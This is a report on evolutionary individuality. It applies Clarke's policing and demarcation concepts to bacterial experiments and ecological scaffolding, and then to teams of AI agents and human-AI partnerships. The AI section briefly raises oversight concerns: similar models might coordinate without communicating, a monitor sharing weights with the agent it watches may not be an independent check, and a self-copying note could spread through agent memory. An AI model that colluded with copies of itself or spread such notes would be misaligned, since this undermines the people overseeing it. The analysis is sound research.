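On Clarke's definition, the sterile mule is not an individual because mules can't evolve. Sterner replies that an evolutionary biologist may still need to count mules, for instance to estimate how much interbreeding reduces the fitness of horses and donkeys. A mare that bears a mule goes through a pregnancy to produce an offspring that will almost certainly leave no descendants. Clarke could treat the number of mules a mare bears as a trait of the mare, just as muscle strength can be treated as a trait of a person. But to record that number, the biologist would still have to know what counts as one mule, which she couldn't learn from Clarke's definition.

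Prieto approaches the matter from the other side and argues that a unit of selection need not be an individual. He makes the case in a manuscript marked as under review at *The Quarterly Review of Biology*. His target is an assumption that he traces to the philosopher David Hull, that only individuals can take part in natural selection. To test it, he needs a definition of "individual" that does not mention selection, and he uses three properties:

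- *Unity:* the parts hold together, and a boundary separates them from other things.
- *Identity:* the thing is distinct from others and remains the same thing over time.
- *Autonomy:* it exists in its own right and is not merely a part or a collection of other things.

Prieto then examines how much of each property is required by eleven concepts of the units that take part in selection, including Clarke's and Godfrey-Smith's. Most require very little. A gene can be a stretch of chromosome with vague ends, because it only needs a lasting structure that cells can copy. Some partnerships between animals and microbes re-form in every generation without reproducing as a unit. Only Okasha's concept of an agent with a single overall goal requires a high degree of all three.

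Adaptations don't show what the individual is either. A honeybee's sting is a complex adaptation, with its own muscles, venom glands and nerve centre, and using it usually kills the bee. Biologists can explain the sting by its benefit to the bee's relatives or to the colony. Prieto argues that it therefore leaves open whether the bee or the colony bears the adaptation.

Prieto gives Clarke's evolutionary individual a low score. Individuating mechanisms can concentrate selection at its level even though its parts may hold together loosely, its boundaries may be vague, it may not last, and it may depend heavily on its members. He concludes that accounts like Clarke's describe *evolvability*, the capacity to evolve, and that "individual" adds little more than a name. He notes that in Clarke's 2025 book the property that comes in degrees is now "evolutionary potential". He would prefer authors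 to write "unit" unless they explain what they mean by individuality.

Clarke can accept much of this. She wants to know what biologists should count when they predict evolution, and she is free to call those things individuals. But if the word means only "unit of selection", she has less right to rely on ordinary judgements about which things are individuals. One of her reasons for rejecting the herds of giraffes that exist only on paper is that it is so counterintuitive to call them individuals. That intuition is then weak evidence, and her argument has to rest on the absence of any mechanism that maintains the herds.

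Prieto probably underestimates how much identity Clarke's definition requires. A collective can be short-lived and still have a strong capacity for selection, as many bacteria do. But if its membership keeps changing, heritable differences between collectives soon fade, as they do when no wall keeps out cells from elsewhere. Offspring collectives must also resemble their own parents more than they do other collectives, so there must be a fact about which collective came from which. Prieto is more convincing about autonomy, which Clarke's definition hardly requires.

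Clarke's 2016 measure also doesn't quite describe evolvability, since collectives can have a between-collective share close to 1 and still hardly evolve. Prieto's description fits Clarke's later idea of evolutionary potential much better.

His argument is about what biologists should call the things Clarke's definition picks out, so it does not affect the distinction between policing and demarcation. A biologist who replaced Clarke's "individual" with "unit" would still have to find out whether a bottleneck had weakened selection among cells or strengthened selection between bodies.

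## How the mechanisms arise, and whether they may lie outside the individual

Germ lines and fair meiosis look like products of selection between collectives, but that selection seems to require such mechanisms to exist already. Prieto calls this a chicken-and-egg situation. Some mechanisms avoid the problem because they need not have evolved through selection between collectives. Egg-eating by honeybee workers, for example, probably spread because it favours the workers' closer relatives. For the other mechanisms, Clarke relies on her view that individuality comes in degrees, so that weak selection between collectives can start before complex mechanisms exist.

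### Sticky cells

The sticky mutation that Clarke imagines arises by chance, without earlier selection between clumps, and is a precondition of that selection. A germ line evolves through selection between collectives, which can begin without it. Clarke connects the two kinds of mechanism by a feedback. If cells do better in clumps than alone, the weak selection between the first clumps can favour mutations that make clumps sturdier. Sturdier clumps undergo stronger selection as wholes, which can favour more complex mechanisms.

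Clarke says little about how the clumps reproduce. If they separated into single cells that formed new clumps at random, a successful clump would have no particular offspring to resemble it, as with a migrant pool. Inheritance is much stronger when each new clump is a piece broken off an old one, as in snowflake yeast.

Real bacteria go through the first steps of Clarke's story. *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which soon uses up the oxygen in a vial of still broth. Mutations that make the cells overproduce a kind of glue arise repeatedly. Daughter cells then stay together and form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making glue puts each cell at a disadvantage, but the trait spreads because cells in the mat get oxygen.

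Further mutations in the mat produce smooth cells, which make no glue but still benefit from the mat. They multiply until the mat weakens and collapses. A mat also has no way of its own to produce another mat, so it is an evolutionary dead end. A single mutation that made cells sticky was enough to form a group here, but not to set off the feedback that Clarke describes.

### Reeds in a pond

In 2013 Clarke left open whether individuals must have their mechanisms "within their own skins, so to speak". She suggested that mechanisms in the environment might suffice, especially early in a transition, if they are stable enough for their effects to be heritable.

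Black, Bourrat and Rainey described such a case in detail in 2020, under the name *ecological scaffolding*. As *Individuality Through Ecology* explains, the cells in their example live in separate patches of food. When the food in a patch runs out, the cells there die. Occasionally, some cells disperse and settle in empty patches. The cells need no special way of forming groups, because the patches group them.

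*Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues, 2025) describes how bacterial mats could grow around separate reeds in a pond. Occasionally a mat sinks, and cells from another mat colonise the vacant reed. The mats then have births, deaths and parents, even though none has evolved a way to reproduce.

Patches can change what selection favours. Suppose each patch has enough food for 1,000 cell divisions and starts with one cell. Fast cells divide every hour, slow cells divide every two hours, and dispersal happens after 16 hours. The descendants of a fast cell run out of food during the tenth hour and die, so none disperse. A slow cell has 256 living descendants after 16 hours, any of which can found a new group.

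In a patch that starts with one cell of each type, the fast cells outgrow the slow ones, and the food again runs out in the tenth hour. Selection therefore favours fast growth within a mixed patch but slow growth between patches. If the cells dispersed after eight hours, however, a patch of fast cells would have 256 cells to send out and a patch of slow cells only 16, so selection would favour fast growth both within and between patches.

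In Clarke's terms, the features of the scaffold do different work:

- *Gaps between patches* demarcate. They keep cells from mixing, which preserves the differences between groups.
- *The death of whole groups* also demarcates, because it frees patches for the offspring of surviving groups. A group's traits then affect how many successors it has.
- *Limited dispersal* polices if only one or a few cells settle in each empty patch, because the new group starts with few inherited differences. It also demarcates if those cells come from a single patch, which gives the new group one parent to resemble.

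The gaps would not police by themselves, since fast and slow cells that start in the same patch go on competing there.

#### Does an outside mechanism count?

Clarke defines individuating mechanisms by their effects, so her definitions of policing and demarcation allow a reed to count as one. The groups in the pond take part in selection, and a biologist who ignored them would make worse predictions. This is a good reason to count them as individuals to some degree while the reeds remain.

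Unlike stickiness, however, the reed a mat gets may not depend on its cells. If every mat gets the same sort of reed, mats have no differences in their reeds to pass on, so selection between mats can't improve the reeds. Clarke's feedback needs mechanisms that vary between groups and pass to their offspring. An outside mechanism can therefore start a transition, but more complex mechanisms can evolve only if they depend on inherited traits of the groups. Those traits could include a habit of choosing or building a good site, so the mechanism need not lie inside the individual.

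### Two life cycles for *Pseudomonas*

Hammerschmidt and colleagues put their bacteria into a scaffold made of glass vials. They reasoned that the smooth cells that destroy a mat could also seed new mats if some of their descendants mutated back to making glue. A *line* in the experiment was a succession of mats, each descended from the one before.

Each generation had two stages. In the first, a mat grew for six days from a single sticky colony. It had to stay intact and produce some smooth cells, which the researchers moved to a fresh vial. In the second, those cells had three days to produce sticky cells again, and one colony of the most common sticky type founded the next mat. All 120 lines in a first trial died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats did not produce enough smooth cells in time.

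The researchers then added competition between lines. They divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight, and whenever a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. They ran this *cheat-embracing* regime for ten generations. In a parallel *cheat-purging* regime, also with 120 lines, they used sticky cells to found both stages and left the smooth cells behind. At the end, they compared representatives of the evolved lines with newly made sticky types.

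| | Cheat-embracing | Cheat-purging |
|---|---|---|
| Cells that found the second stage | Smooth | Sticky |
| Fitness of lines (offspring mats, relative to a marked competitor) | Rose | Rose |
| Fitness of cells (number in a mat after six days) | Fell | Rose |
| Appearance of smooth cells in mats | Earlier and more reliable | Later and less common |

Under the cheat-purging regime, lines did better because their cells did better. Hammerschmidt and colleagues accept that this could be a by-product of selection on cells, much as a herd of deer can be fast just because each deer is fast. Cell growth can't explain the improvement under the cheat-embracing regime, where mats contained fewer cells and smooth cells grew no faster than before. The researchers attribute it to selection for changing reliably from one stage to the next.

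They describe line fitness as having become "decoupled" from cell fitness, but the two measures cover different periods. Cell fitness is the number of cells after six days, while line fitness depends on the whole cycle. If a line dies, none of its cells have descendants in the next generation, however many there were on the sixth day. The result therefore shows only that rapid growth within a mat no longer predicted long-term success, not that lines benefited at the expense of their cells. The statistical evidence was also fairly weak for the rise in line fitness (p = 0.039), though clearer for the fall in cell numbers (p = 0.003).

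#### A genetic switch

The fittest line had evolved a genetic switch between sticky and smooth cells. A mutation had damaged *mutS*, a DNA repair gene, so the bacteria made more copying errors in runs of the DNA letter G. One run of seven Gs lies in *wspR*, a gene that controls glue production. Adding a G turned the gene off and made the cells smooth, and losing it made them sticky again. When the researchers repaired *mutS*, the line changed stages much less reliably. The switch arose in only one line, but that line's descendants took over all eight places in its population.

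The researchers supplied the main policing mechanism by starting each mat from one colony. They also demarcated the lines by keeping them in separate vials and replacing failures with copies of survivors. The bacteria mostly added demarcation. The switch helped a mat to have offspring that could form mats and reproduce, which made success more heritable from one mat to the next. It also made smooth cells appear sooner and did not stop them from multiplying inside the mat.

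The bacteria showed slight signs of policing under the other regime, where fewer mats produced smooth cells. Hammerschmidt and colleagues suggest that suppression of cheats might have begun to evolve there. If so, the life cycle the researchers imposed influenced which of the two functions the bacteria began to take over.

### When the members are of different kinds

Scaffolding may also help unlike partners become one individual, as *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* points out. Inheritance is then harder, because a new community has to receive the right mixture. Suppose selection favours communities with equal numbers of red and green cells, and each new community starts with ten cells drawn at random from a balanced parent. Only about a quarter will start with five of each.

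Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*, modelled this problem mathematically. Their model keeps communities apart and imposes selection between them, while the cells inside continue to reproduce and mutate. Resemblance between parent and offspring communities can then evolve, because selection favours cells whose interactions restore the mixture. For example, if each colour grows faster when it is rare, a community that starts with seven red cells and three green ones will move back towards equal numbers.

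This usefully adds to Clarke's account by showing how one of Lewontin's conditions can become stronger after selection between groups has begun. The cells' interactions take over one part of demarcation, inheritance. The separation of the communities and the selection between them still come from outside.

### Taking the scaffold away

Most familiar organisms have no such scaffold around them, so a full account has to explain how their ancestors came to do without one. In *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024) call a trait *endogenised* if it remains stable after the conditions that favoured it have gone. They modelled cells (or other things that multiply) in patches of food to find out when this can happen.

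Each time a cell in the model uses a unit of food, it either divides or leaves to look for an empty patch. When the food is gone, every cell in the patch dies and the food returns. In the simplest version, each cell has a fixed probability of dividing, and this probability can evolve. The best probability depends on how much food a patch holds, so when patch size changes, the trait changes with it and keeps no trace of the earlier conditions.

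In another version, cells respond to company. A lone cell divides with probability θ, and a cell that shares its patch divides with probability 1 − θ. When θ is 0.5, cells ignore one another. When θ is 1, they coordinate perfectly: a lone cell always divides, and then one of the pair always leaves. The patch is never empty while food remains. These rules imply the following average numbers of cells sent out from a patch that starts with one cell:

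| Food in the patch | No coordination (θ = 0.5) | Partial coordination (θ = 0.66) | Perfect coordination (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 3.1 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 100 units | 7.5 | 5.0 | 50 |

In small patches, partial coordination is already better than none, so selection can lead all the way to perfect coordination. In large patches, partial coordination is worse than none, because cells with company tend to leave, the last cell often leaves too, and most of the food goes unused. So selection there can't take a population from independence to perfect coordination by small steps, even though perfect coordination would be by far the best.

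Doulcier and colleagues simulated large patches becoming small for a time and then large again. If the patches stayed small long enough for the cells to get past the worst point, near θ = 0.66, the cells went on to coordinate perfectly and kept doing so in large patches. If the large patches returned too soon, the population went back to about 0.41, slightly below independence. Endogenisation thus needs an obstacle that exists without the scaffold and disappears while the scaffold is present, and the population must get past that point before the scaffold is removed.

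The scaffold doesn't have to disappear. When the simulation included patches of many sizes, coordination evolved in patches with less than about 39 units of food. Coordinated cells then spread back into the richer patches and displaced the original type. A rare kind of place could therefore start a transition whose results spread far beyond it.

This clearly shows that a trait can outlast the conditions that produced it, but Doulcier and colleagues remove only a small part of the scaffold. They enlarge the patches and change nothing else. Cells still live in separate patches, each new group still starts from one cell, and whole groups still die, so policing and demarcation from outside continue throughout. The groups are also tiny, with one or two cells when coordination is perfect, and the effect tends to disappear in versions of the model with larger groups.

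#### Ten more generations of bacteria

In a 2025 experiment, Doulcier and colleagues tested the *Pseudomonas* switch further. They kept the successful line and a copy of it with *mutS* repaired for ten more generations, both in ordinary vials and in vials twice as wide, where it was harder for mats to stay intact. Each of the four treatments had 48 lines.

Lines with the switch died out much less often. In the wide vials, the lines without it nearly died out, but in the second generation one of them acquired a mutation in another DNA-repair gene, *mutL*, which restored rapid switching. Every line that survived to the end of that treatment descended from this one. When the researchers reversed the mutation, most of the advantage disappeared. Switching had evolved a second time, through a different gene, which is good evidence that it matters for the success of lines and was not an accident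 of the first experiment.

Few of the lines with the switch in ordinary vials failed at first, but after the third generation their mats unexpectedly became less durable and they changed stages less reliably. Doulcier and colleagues think the low death rate was probably responsible. When few lines die, few are replaced, so there is little selection between lines, and selection among the cells within each line can weaken traits that benefit the line. If they are right, the switch's maintenance still depended on the researchers' rule for replacing failed lines.

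### Testing whether a collective has taken over

A researcher could disable a mechanism that belongs to the collective and leave the scaffold in place, as the repair of *mutS* did, to find out whether the mechanism contributes anything. To find out whether the mechanism is sufficient, she would have to remove the scaffold and leave the mechanism intact.

Policing and demarcation need separate tests of this second kind. For policing, she could start each new group from many cells of different lines and see whether cheats spread. *Dictyostelium* did badly under similar conditions, where thorough mixing caused many amoebae to lose the ability to form fruiting bodies. For demarcation, she could let groups meet and see whether they stay distinct and produce offspring that resemble them. A *Botryllus* colony that rejects its neighbours would do well at staying distinct.

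An experiment by Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues, in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, suggests that *Pseudomonas* lines would do badly if they were not kept apart. In one treatment, cells from different lines competed intensely during the dispersal stage, and selection favoured cell growth and acted against traits that helped the group. The researchers conclude that a transition benefits from surroundings that keep groups apart both while they form a body and while they disperse. The experiment shows how separation helps as lines evolve, but not whether lines that had already evolved a switch could manage without it.

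The length of a test also matters. In their 2024 paper, Doulcier and colleagues distinguish traits that disappear within one or a few generations, traits that last until new mutants displace them, and traits that resist such mutants. They put the community traits in the 2020 model in the second group. A collective that seemed to manage without its scaffold for five generations might still lose that ability over fifty. In simulations by Vessman and colleagues, communities lost almost all of their earlier improvement within 25 rounds once the researchers stopped rebuilding them.

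A reasonable test is whether collectives differ in how well they police and demarcate themselves, and whether their offspring inherit those differences. Requiring complete independence would be too strict, since even a honeybee colony needs a cavity to nest in. The *Pseudomonas* switch passes the test for demarcation, although it is a crude mechanism that works by damaging DNA repair.

The experiment's design may have prevented anything subtler from evolving. The researchers identified sticky and smooth cells by how their colonies looked on a plate, which favoured lasting genetic changes over the changes in gene activity that turn one cell type into another in an animal. They now select germ cells by their ability to disperse. In 2025 they reported that lines can evolve developmental control under the new procedure, but they had not yet published the results.

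## Which function shared weights and orchestration would serve in collections of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers can run many agents as a team. The agents often have *shared weights*, meaning they all run on the same trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds. They may also work under *orchestration*, in which software or a lead agent controls which tasks, resources and messages the other agents get, and can stop them. Shared weights may seem to make a team a clone, with orchestration policing it.

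Whether either comparison holds depends on what passes from one round of agents to the next. Clarke defines policing and demarcation by their effects on selection, which causes evolution only when there is heritable variance in fitness. If an operator starts a team, uses its answer and deletes everything else, there is no selection to suppress or enable, however tightly the operator controlled the team. Clarke wrote her definitions for living things, and extending them to AI agents is this report's inference.

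### What a team could pass on

At least four things could pass from one round to the next:

- *Weights:* a developer can copy a model's weights exactly, or alter a copy by further training, called *fine-tuning*.
- *Prompts:* these are the written instructions an agent starts with, which people or other models can rewrite between rounds.
- *Stored memories:* an agent can save notes that it or another agent reads later.
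- *Team designs:* these include the number of agents, the role of each and who reports to whom.

All four can vary, and an operator can make more copies of the versions that do well. For instance, a note does well when more agents load it.

A team might also retain things without copying them. Suppose it has 100 notes, 20 of them useful, and deletes half its notes every week, starting with the useless ones. The useful share rises from 20% to 40% and then to 80%, and after the third week only useful notes remain. Deletion then can't improve the collection. For selection to continue, agents have to write new notes or copy old ones with changes.

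In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes today's large language models as having "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, but the models do not reproduce independently. He compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which changes acquired during life pass to later generations. The description suits a single model that a company keeps updating, but it fits less well when a developer fine-tunes several copies and keeps the one that scores best, because the copies then briefly form a population of competing variants.

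Deliberate changes can look like selection too. If an operator rewrites every agent's prompt, the whole population changes although no agent has outcompeted another. This change would fall under the transmission term of Price's equation, not the selection term. So a team's improvement over several rounds does not by itself show that selection improved it.

AI agents are easier to study than aphids in one respect. Clarke imagines magical glasses that would let a biologist see every gene copy in a living thing, and an operator who keeps good records can do something similar by searching the saved files and counting the copies of a note or prompt. Clarke thinks the glasses would not be enough, and the same reasoning applies to agents. Two prompts can differ in ways that don't affect an agent's success, and two agents with the same prompt can inherit different memories.

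#### Which things are the members?

Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* (2025), named after the aspen grove, lists several things people might mean by "an AI". It could be a single conversation, everything that runs on one set of weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through many updates. One reader, commenting on the essay, adds systems built from several agents, whose parts may run on different models and leave notes for later parts. They think such a system may be more like an organisation.

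The essay is mainly about which of these things we should treat as having goals or a self. Clarke asks which of them selection can act on, and the two questions may have different answers. We can apply her terms to teams by treating each agent, with its own prompt and memory, as a member and the team as the collective. Choosing different members could change which mechanisms count as policing, as it does for a clump of cells with a parasite.

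### What shared weights do

When all the agents in a team run on the same weights, no agent can outdo a teammate by having better weights. Shared weights can therefore serve a policing function, because they remove one source of variation within the team, as clonality does within a body.

Clarke objects that clonality is fragile because mutation soon ends it. Shared weights could be more secure. A model's weights normally stay fixed while its agents work, and an operator can load every agent from the same file at the start of each round. If something altered one agent's copy, the next restart would erase the change. The file is then like a germ line, and the running agents are like body cells, whose mutations die with them. The policing mechanism is the rule of restarting from one file, rather than the agents' similarity. If each agent could fine-tune its own copy and keep the result, agents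 that started with the same weights might all differ within days.

This policing covers only differences in weights. Agents can still inherit different prompts and memories, much as genetically identical aphids can inherit different bacteria. *The Pando Problem* points out that the same weights could support both a polite, helpful character and a sneaky one. It adds that developers could probably recreate a character by fine-tuning a different model. Shared weights are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agents to behave alike.

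If every team uses the same model, shared weights remove differences between teams as well as within them, and selection between teams could have used those differences. If each team has its own model, shared only by its members, the weights are uniform within teams but can still vary between them, as genes can when each body grows from one cell.

#### Similar agents may cooperate anyway

*The Pando Problem* also argues that similar AI systems might coordinate without communicating. If one system expects others like it to choose as it does, it can treat its own likely choice as evidence of theirs. To illustrate why such systems are hard to set against each other, the essay describes holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. It is hard to produce a real fight, because whatever controls one hand knows too much about the other.

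Even if this is right, neither coordination nor surveillance is policing. An agent that reports every mistake has no policing effect if the operator keeps copying the prompts of the agents that make those mistakes. The essay's argument also raises a separate worry that a watcher with the same weights as the agent it watches may not be an independent check.

### Three ways of running the teams

The effect of shared weights is clearest when we compare teams that differ in what they keep.

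| Arrangement | Inherited differences within teams | Inherited differences between teams | Where selection can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teams use one model and erase everything else | None | None | Nowhere |
| Each team has its own fine-tuned model and erases everything else | None | In weights | Between teams |
| All teams use one model, and agents copy notes from any team | In notes | In notes, but they fade | Mainly among agents |

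When all the teams run one model and nothing else is kept, they may still get very different results, because one has easier tasks or better luck. Suppose the operator replaces the three worst teams with new ones described as copies of the best. The new teams load the same weights and begin with the same prompts and blank memories, so they are no different from copies of the worst. Nothing that caused the differences in success passes on, so selection is zero at both levels and the between-collective share is undefined.

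Suppose there are four teams, each with one fine-tuned model shared by all its agents, and the operator replaces the two worst teams with copies of the two best. Selection then acts between teams but not within them, because the agents in a team inherit nothing that distinguishes them from one another. If the agents start saving their own notes from one round to the next, selection within teams can begin even though their weights are still identical.

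A successful team of this kind might still be like a herd of fleet deer, in that each agent does well by itself. The operator could test this by moving an agent with the best model to another team. If the agent does just as well there, the original team's success may be just the sum of its agents' success. If it does well only among agents like itself, its success depends on the team as a whole. Clarke's definitions seem to allow selection between teams in both cases, as they do for the giraffes that prefer the company of giraffes their own height.

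In the third arrangement, agents read notes from every team and copy the ones that help, so useful notes spread with little hindrance from team boundaries. Even teams that start out different become alike, as collectives of cells do when no wall keeps outsiders away. If a fifth of the agents in each large team copy a random agent from the whole population in every round, holding a note only if that agent does, about a tenth of the original variance between teams is left after five rounds.

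A note could also spread without helping any agent, for example if it contained an instruction to save a copy in every folder the reader can open. Such a note would be like a transposon while it spread within a team, and more like a contagious cancer once it moved between teams. Rainey also uses contagious cancer as a biological parallel in his discussion of AI. An operator who counted only agents or teams would miss the competition among notes.

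### What orchestration does

Assigning tasks does not by itself police a team. A lead agent might give nearly all the computing time to one agent and leave the other nine idle. But if the operator then deletes all ten, or saves the notes of all ten equally, the unequal split does not affect what later agents inherit. The idle agents are in a similar position to sterile workers.

Orchestration polices when it makes members' own traits matter less to which traits later agents inherit. It can do this through any of Lewontin's three conditions:

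- *Variation:* the orchestrator gives every agent the same prompt at the start of each round.
- *Effect on fitness:* it copies every agent's notes equally often, whatever the agent's score.
- *Inheritance:* it erases each agent's notes after every task.

Stopping an agent can also be a form of policing. If an agent overwrites its teammates' notes with its own, stopping it keeps its notes from replacing everyone else's. But an orchestrator that regularly keeps the best agents and discards the rest does the opposite of policing, because it promotes selection among the members.

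#### Choosing agents or choosing teams

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two teams of ten agents all run on the same weights. Some agents are *checkers*, whose prompts tell them to check their teammates' work as well as do their own. If p is the proportion of checkers in a team, a checker finishes 2 + 10p tasks in each round and any other agent finishes 5 + 10p. Checking helps the whole team, but a checker finishes three fewer tasks per round than a teammate that doesn't check. The first team begins with eight checkers and the second with two.

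The operator wants twenty agents for the next round. She could make two copies of each of the ten best agents across both teams and deal the copies evenly into two new teams. She could make two copies of each team's five best agents and leave the copies in that team. Or she could copy the better team whole and discard the other. She breaks ties between agents at random.

| Checkers among the twenty agents | Best ten agents, then mixed | Best five in each team | Better team copied whole |
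|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 round | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| After 2 rounds | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| After 3 rounds | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| After 4 rounds | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Copying the ten best agents works well at first. The checkers in the first team finish ten tasks each, while even the best agents in the second team finish only seven, so all ten winners come from the first team, just as if the operator had copied it whole. But both new teams have eight checkers, so the only remaining differences are within teams. Checkers always do worse than their teammates, and after four rounds none are left.

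Copying the best five agents in each team never favours checkers. By Price's equation, selection in the first round under this rule is zero between teams and −0.2 within them. When the operator copies the whole of the better team, selection is 0.3 between teams and zero within them. The average agent eventually finishes 10.6 tasks per round under whole-team copying and 5 under the other two rules. Sharing weights doesn't change this result, because the agents differ in their prompts.

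Whole-team copying both polices and demarcates. It gives every member the same number of copies, so a selfish agent gains nothing over its teammates, much as in fair meiosis. It also gives each new team a single parent team to resemble.

#### Keeping some differences between teams

Under whole-team copying, the checkers stay at 80% because the two teams have become identical, leaving no differences for selection to act on. A team with ten checkers would do better still, but nothing in the example can produce one, because exact copying makes inheritance very reliable but supplies no mutations. An operator who wanted further improvement would have to rewrite some prompts, fine-tune some models or recombine parts of different teams. In Clarke's terms, these steps could also demarcate, for the same reason that sex and mutation do.

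Keeping teams separate helps preserve the differences that these steps create, but only if the separation covers whatever the agents inherit. Blocking messages between teams would achieve little if all the agents could still read and write notes in one shared folder. Isolation, like a cell wall, also does nothing to limit competition within a team.

Rainey notes that researchers have long used digital organisms and evolutionary computation to explore how artificial systems might replicate and evolve. An experiment that did this with teams of agents would need to report more than a rising score. It could select teams either by their results or at random, and cross this with the same choice for the agents within them, as Goodnight did with plants. Comparing the four combinations would help show how much each kind of selection contributed. Some teams should also receive rewritten prompts without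 selection, in case the rewriting alone explains the improvement.

### Whether the operator's control belongs to the team

In all these examples, the operator decides what to copy. Clarke allows that outside mechanisms might count if they are stable enough for their effects to be heritable. A company that copied whole teams for years might meet this condition, though one that changed its copying rule every week probably would not.

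Clarke's later view that individuality should be intrinsic to a unit gives some reason for doubt. Two identical teams could have very different capacities for selection if one team's operator copies whole teams and the other's picks out the best agents.

Selection between teams can improve a mechanism only if teams pass it on to new teams. Suppose the operator runs one program that erases every agent's notes after each task. The program is the same for every team, like the reeds in the pond, so selection between teams can't improve it.

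Now suppose that the instruction to erase notes is part of a lead agent's prompt. Some teams have it and others don't, and when the operator copies a successful team, she copies the lead agent too. The new team inherits its parent's policing mechanism, and selection between teams can favour better versions. The mechanism passes the same test as the *Pseudomonas* switch, so it can reasonably count as the team's own, even though the operator owns the computers and still does the copying.

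The same piece of software could therefore be an outside mechanism in one project and a team's own mechanism in another. A researcher could test how far a team depended on the outside mechanism by removing the operator's restrictions and letting agents from different teams exchange notes. A team that could reject harmful notes would have some demarcation of its own, though it might still depend on the operator to reproduce.

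### Comparisons that include humans

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that as AI and the people who use it become more interdependent, they could come to function as one integrated individual, with selection acting on the whole. They ask readers to consider an AI system that is spread across the world and "nonreplicating, yet unified in function".

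If there were only one such system, it would have the same problem as Gaia, however well it coordinated its parts. The same problem applies to the suggestion in *The Pando Problem* that today's leading models, which companies train in similar ways, may act as a loosely coordinated "superorganism". The essay offers this as an occasionally useful way of thinking about their behaviour, and it may be, but the essay gives no reason to think there is a population of these superorganisms for selection to act on.

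Rainey makes a similar distinction in his 2026 paper. He thinks an AI system that persists without reproducing could act as a scaffold, changing which humans do well and making selection more likely to act on humans and AI together. This reverses the roles in the agent teams, where people supply the scaffold and the AI agents are the population. But he regards a combination of human and AI as largely outside the class of full evolutionary individuals unless the combination itself reproduces.

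He describes two other routes that could go further. In the first, AI systems might replicate and evolve as separate lineages, then form partnerships with humans. He expects these partnerships to need policing, sanctions or a choice of partners, because the partners' interests could diverge. In the second, a social rule might ensure that each child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used. Reproducing the AI would then require only transferring algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's, according to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*.

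The inheritance rule would clearly serve demarcation, although Rainey does not sort these arrangements into Clarke's two kinds of mechanism. The rule would let families differ in their combinations of human and AI and pass those differences on. *Medicago* and its root bacteria have no such rule. It would not serve as policing, because it would not limit competition between the partners.

#### Businesses that could have offspring

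Rainey's closest parallel to a copied team is a business. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. He suggests AI could change this if it came to contain a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions. Somebody could then copy the AI into a new setting, where it would recruit people and produce a firm much like its parent. Market competition could favour the combinations of business and AI that most reliably produced similar descendants.

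Copying a firm's entire AI would serve as demarcation, as copying a team of agents does. Rainey also expects such firms to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines, but it is less clear that this would serve as policing. Choosing compliant employees is itself a kind of selection among people. It would suppress later selection within the firm only if it also limited how much employees' differences could shape the routines that new firms inherit.

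Rainey calls his analysis of humans and AI speculative, and he supports it with biological parallels rather than measurements of firms or AI systems. In one parallel, two microbes combined to form the first complex cells. One gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes. Rainey uses this example to warn that having created AI would not guarantee humans the controlling position in a combined individual.

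An evolutionary individual also need not have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a combination of human and AI would need to be a cognitive individual, even if it already had some properties of an evolutionary one. An operator could copy a whole team of agents for many rounds even if the agents had separate memories and conflicting goals. Conversely, an AI system might have one consistent character and a long memory but leave no successors. Like the mule, it would be easy to count as one thing but could not evolve by natural selection.
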